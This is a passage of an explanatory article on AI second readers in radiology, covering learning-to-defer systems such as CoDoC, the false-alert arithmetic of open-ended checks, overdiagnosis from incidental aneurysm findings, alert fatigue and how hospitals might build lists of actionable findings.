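Vision-language models could widen this check because they do not depend on a fixed list. Shin's second model recovered every omitted danger, but it worked from a written description that already named the danger. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a study in which researchers added findings to chest X-ray reports or removed them. Models given both the X-ray and the report detected these errors better than models given only the text. However, the findings that radiologists leave out in practice are likely to be fainter, or further from the clinical question, than those removed by deleting a sentence at random.

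### Software that decides who reads

Instead of widening the question, some researchers try to match each case with the reader who is more likely to get it right. This is known as learning to defer, an approach that David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018. From past cases, the software estimates how often the AI and the human reader are right on cases like the new one, and it hands the case to the person if

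chance that the person is right > chance that the AI is right

Suppose an AI reader is right on 95% of straightforward X-rays and 80% of those taken after surgery, while a radiologist is right on 92% and 90%. If a fifth of the X-rays follow surgery, the AI alone is right 92% of the time and the radiologist 91.6%. Giving the radiologist the post-surgical X-rays and the AI the rest raises accuracy to 94%. In some versions of this approach, developers also use the human reader's record to train the AI to focus on the cases that reader tends to get wrong.

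Google DeepMind's CoDoC, published in 2023, applied the idea to existing medical AI. It left the AI reader unchanged and learned from the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis in each past case. It used these to determine which scores were reliable enough to accept and which cases should go to a clinician.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, added a third choice to letting the AI decide or passing the case to a person. Their software can also pass the case to a person together with the AI's result. On chest X-rays that several people had read, this did better than the two-way choice, the AI alone, people alone, or people who always saw the AI's result. The third choice is useful because of automation bias, since the software can withhold the AI's result where it is likely to mislead. Other recent work considers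 readers who tire (*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, 2026), bias in the human decisions (*Too Much of the Same*, 2026) and whether a model's stated confidence is a good guide to when it should hand over a brain scan (*Answer or Defer?*, 2026).

Systems that send some cases only to the AI and others only to a person are poorly suited to catching omissions. Each of these cases has just one reader, so any finding that only the other reader would have caught is missed.

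Software that learns whether to send a scan to a detector or a radiologist also cannot learn about findings that nobody has labelled, because training rewards it only for matching the recorded answers. Suppose 100 chest CTs each show a breast mass, but only nodules are labelled. If the software sends them all to a nodule detector, none of the masses will be found. If it sends them to radiologists, they would notice about 34 of the masses, judging by the breast-mass experiment. The training score depends only on the nodules, so the software will learn to use the detector if it is slightly better at finding them.

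More cases would help only if someone labelled the masses in them. The anomaly detector for stomach and colon slides does not need such labels, but it produces many false alerts.

### What an open-ended check costs

Every wider question produces more false alerts, and dangerous findings outside the question are rare. Suppose that 1% of cases hold a dangerous second finding and that an open-ended check raises an alert in 12% of the others, the rate in Shin's small test. Among 1,000 cases, the check can raise at most 10 true alerts and will raise about 119 false ones, or 12 for each true alert. In general,

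false alerts per true alert = (1 − p) × f / (p × s)

where p is the share of cases with a dangerous finding, f is the share of other cases that trigger an alert, and s is the share of dangerous findings that the check detects. The 12 assumes that it detects them all. If it detects half, the figure is 24. Given the uncertainty in Shin's 12%, there could be anywhere between 4 and 31 false alerts for each true one.

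| False alerts per true alert, if the check detects every dangerous finding | 1 case in 100 has one | 1 case in 1,000 has one |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of other cases trigger an alert | 12 | 120 |
| 2% trigger an alert | 2 | 20 |
| 0.2% trigger an alert | 0.2 | 2 |

The right-hand column is closer to what happened in the Dutch hospitals, where about 1.4 of every 1,000 X-rays had a confirmed miss. But how often such findings occur depends heavily on what counts as important. The Dutch researchers counted only findings that could affect the patient's outcome. They cite a study by Hwang and colleagues that found relevant missed abnormalities in 2.4% of X-rays reported as normal, and one by Kaviani and colleagues with a figure of 11.3%.

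Whether 119 false alerts are tolerable depends on how long each one takes. At three seconds each, as in the Dutch review, they take six minutes. If a radiologist has to reopen the scan and compare it with earlier ones, spending two minutes per alert, the 119 alerts take about four hours.

### The case against reporting everything

A stronger objection than time is that many findings outside the question, usually called incidental findings, are real but would never have caused harm. Doctors call detecting such an abnormality overdiagnosis, and a patient who learns of one may go through scans, biopsies and months of worry for nothing. Nartker and colleagues cite a review that found at least one incidental finding in 24% of a mixed collection of radiology cases. Following up all of them would mean further tests for about a quarter of patients.

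In *Worthwhile or Not?*, researchers ran a program that detects aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst, over routine brain MRI scans from a university hospital. Specialists identified 71 possible aneurysms, of which the original reports had mentioned only 4. The program found 63 of the other 67.

As a second reader with a different question, the program found 94% of what the reports had left out. But the specialists considered only 14 of the 63 findings to be certain aneurysms, 15 likely and 34 unlikely. Most of the 63 measured between 2 and 4 mm. A hospital that reported every one would have told more than thirty people about a possible aneurysm they probably did not have.

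Frequent false alerts also wear down the people who receive them, which is known as alert fatigue. The outside radiologist in the Dutch study rejected more than 99% of the flags. Someone who rejects that many every day may come to expect each new flag to be wrong and dismiss the rare true one, which will look much like the rest.

The usual reply is that software can search for everything but raise alerts only for findings that need action. A tension pneumothorax or a large breast mass would trigger an alert, but wear in the spine would not. This answers much of the concern about overdiagnosis, since most of the harm comes from findings that would not have improved the patient's care.

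Restricting the kinds of finding is not enough by itself to keep the number of flags low. The software that the Dutch hospitals tested limited its alerts to seven kinds and still produced 151 flags for each confirmed miss. Setting a minimum size, as in the emergency CT check, removes many doubtful spots. Comparing images with earlier ones would remove others. Of the 47 findings, the hospitals' radiologists rejected 12, including three that were already known and had not changed. Interpreting vague reports better would also help.

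Whether a finding needs action also depends on the patient. A new lung nodule matters more in someone with a treatable cancer than in someone already receiving end-of-life care. A program that is given only the image cannot make that distinction, so a person who knows the patient should decide what to do about its alert.

Any list of actionable findings also narrows the search, and it can omit the same things as the original request. Hospitals should base the list on which findings would harm a patient if nobody acted, whatever the scan was for, rather than on what the available products detect. They can test the list by having a radiologist read a random sample of finished cases without the request form or the list. If 1% of cases hold a dangerous second finding, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, which is too few to measure how often each kind occurs but enough to reveal some kinds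 missing from the list.
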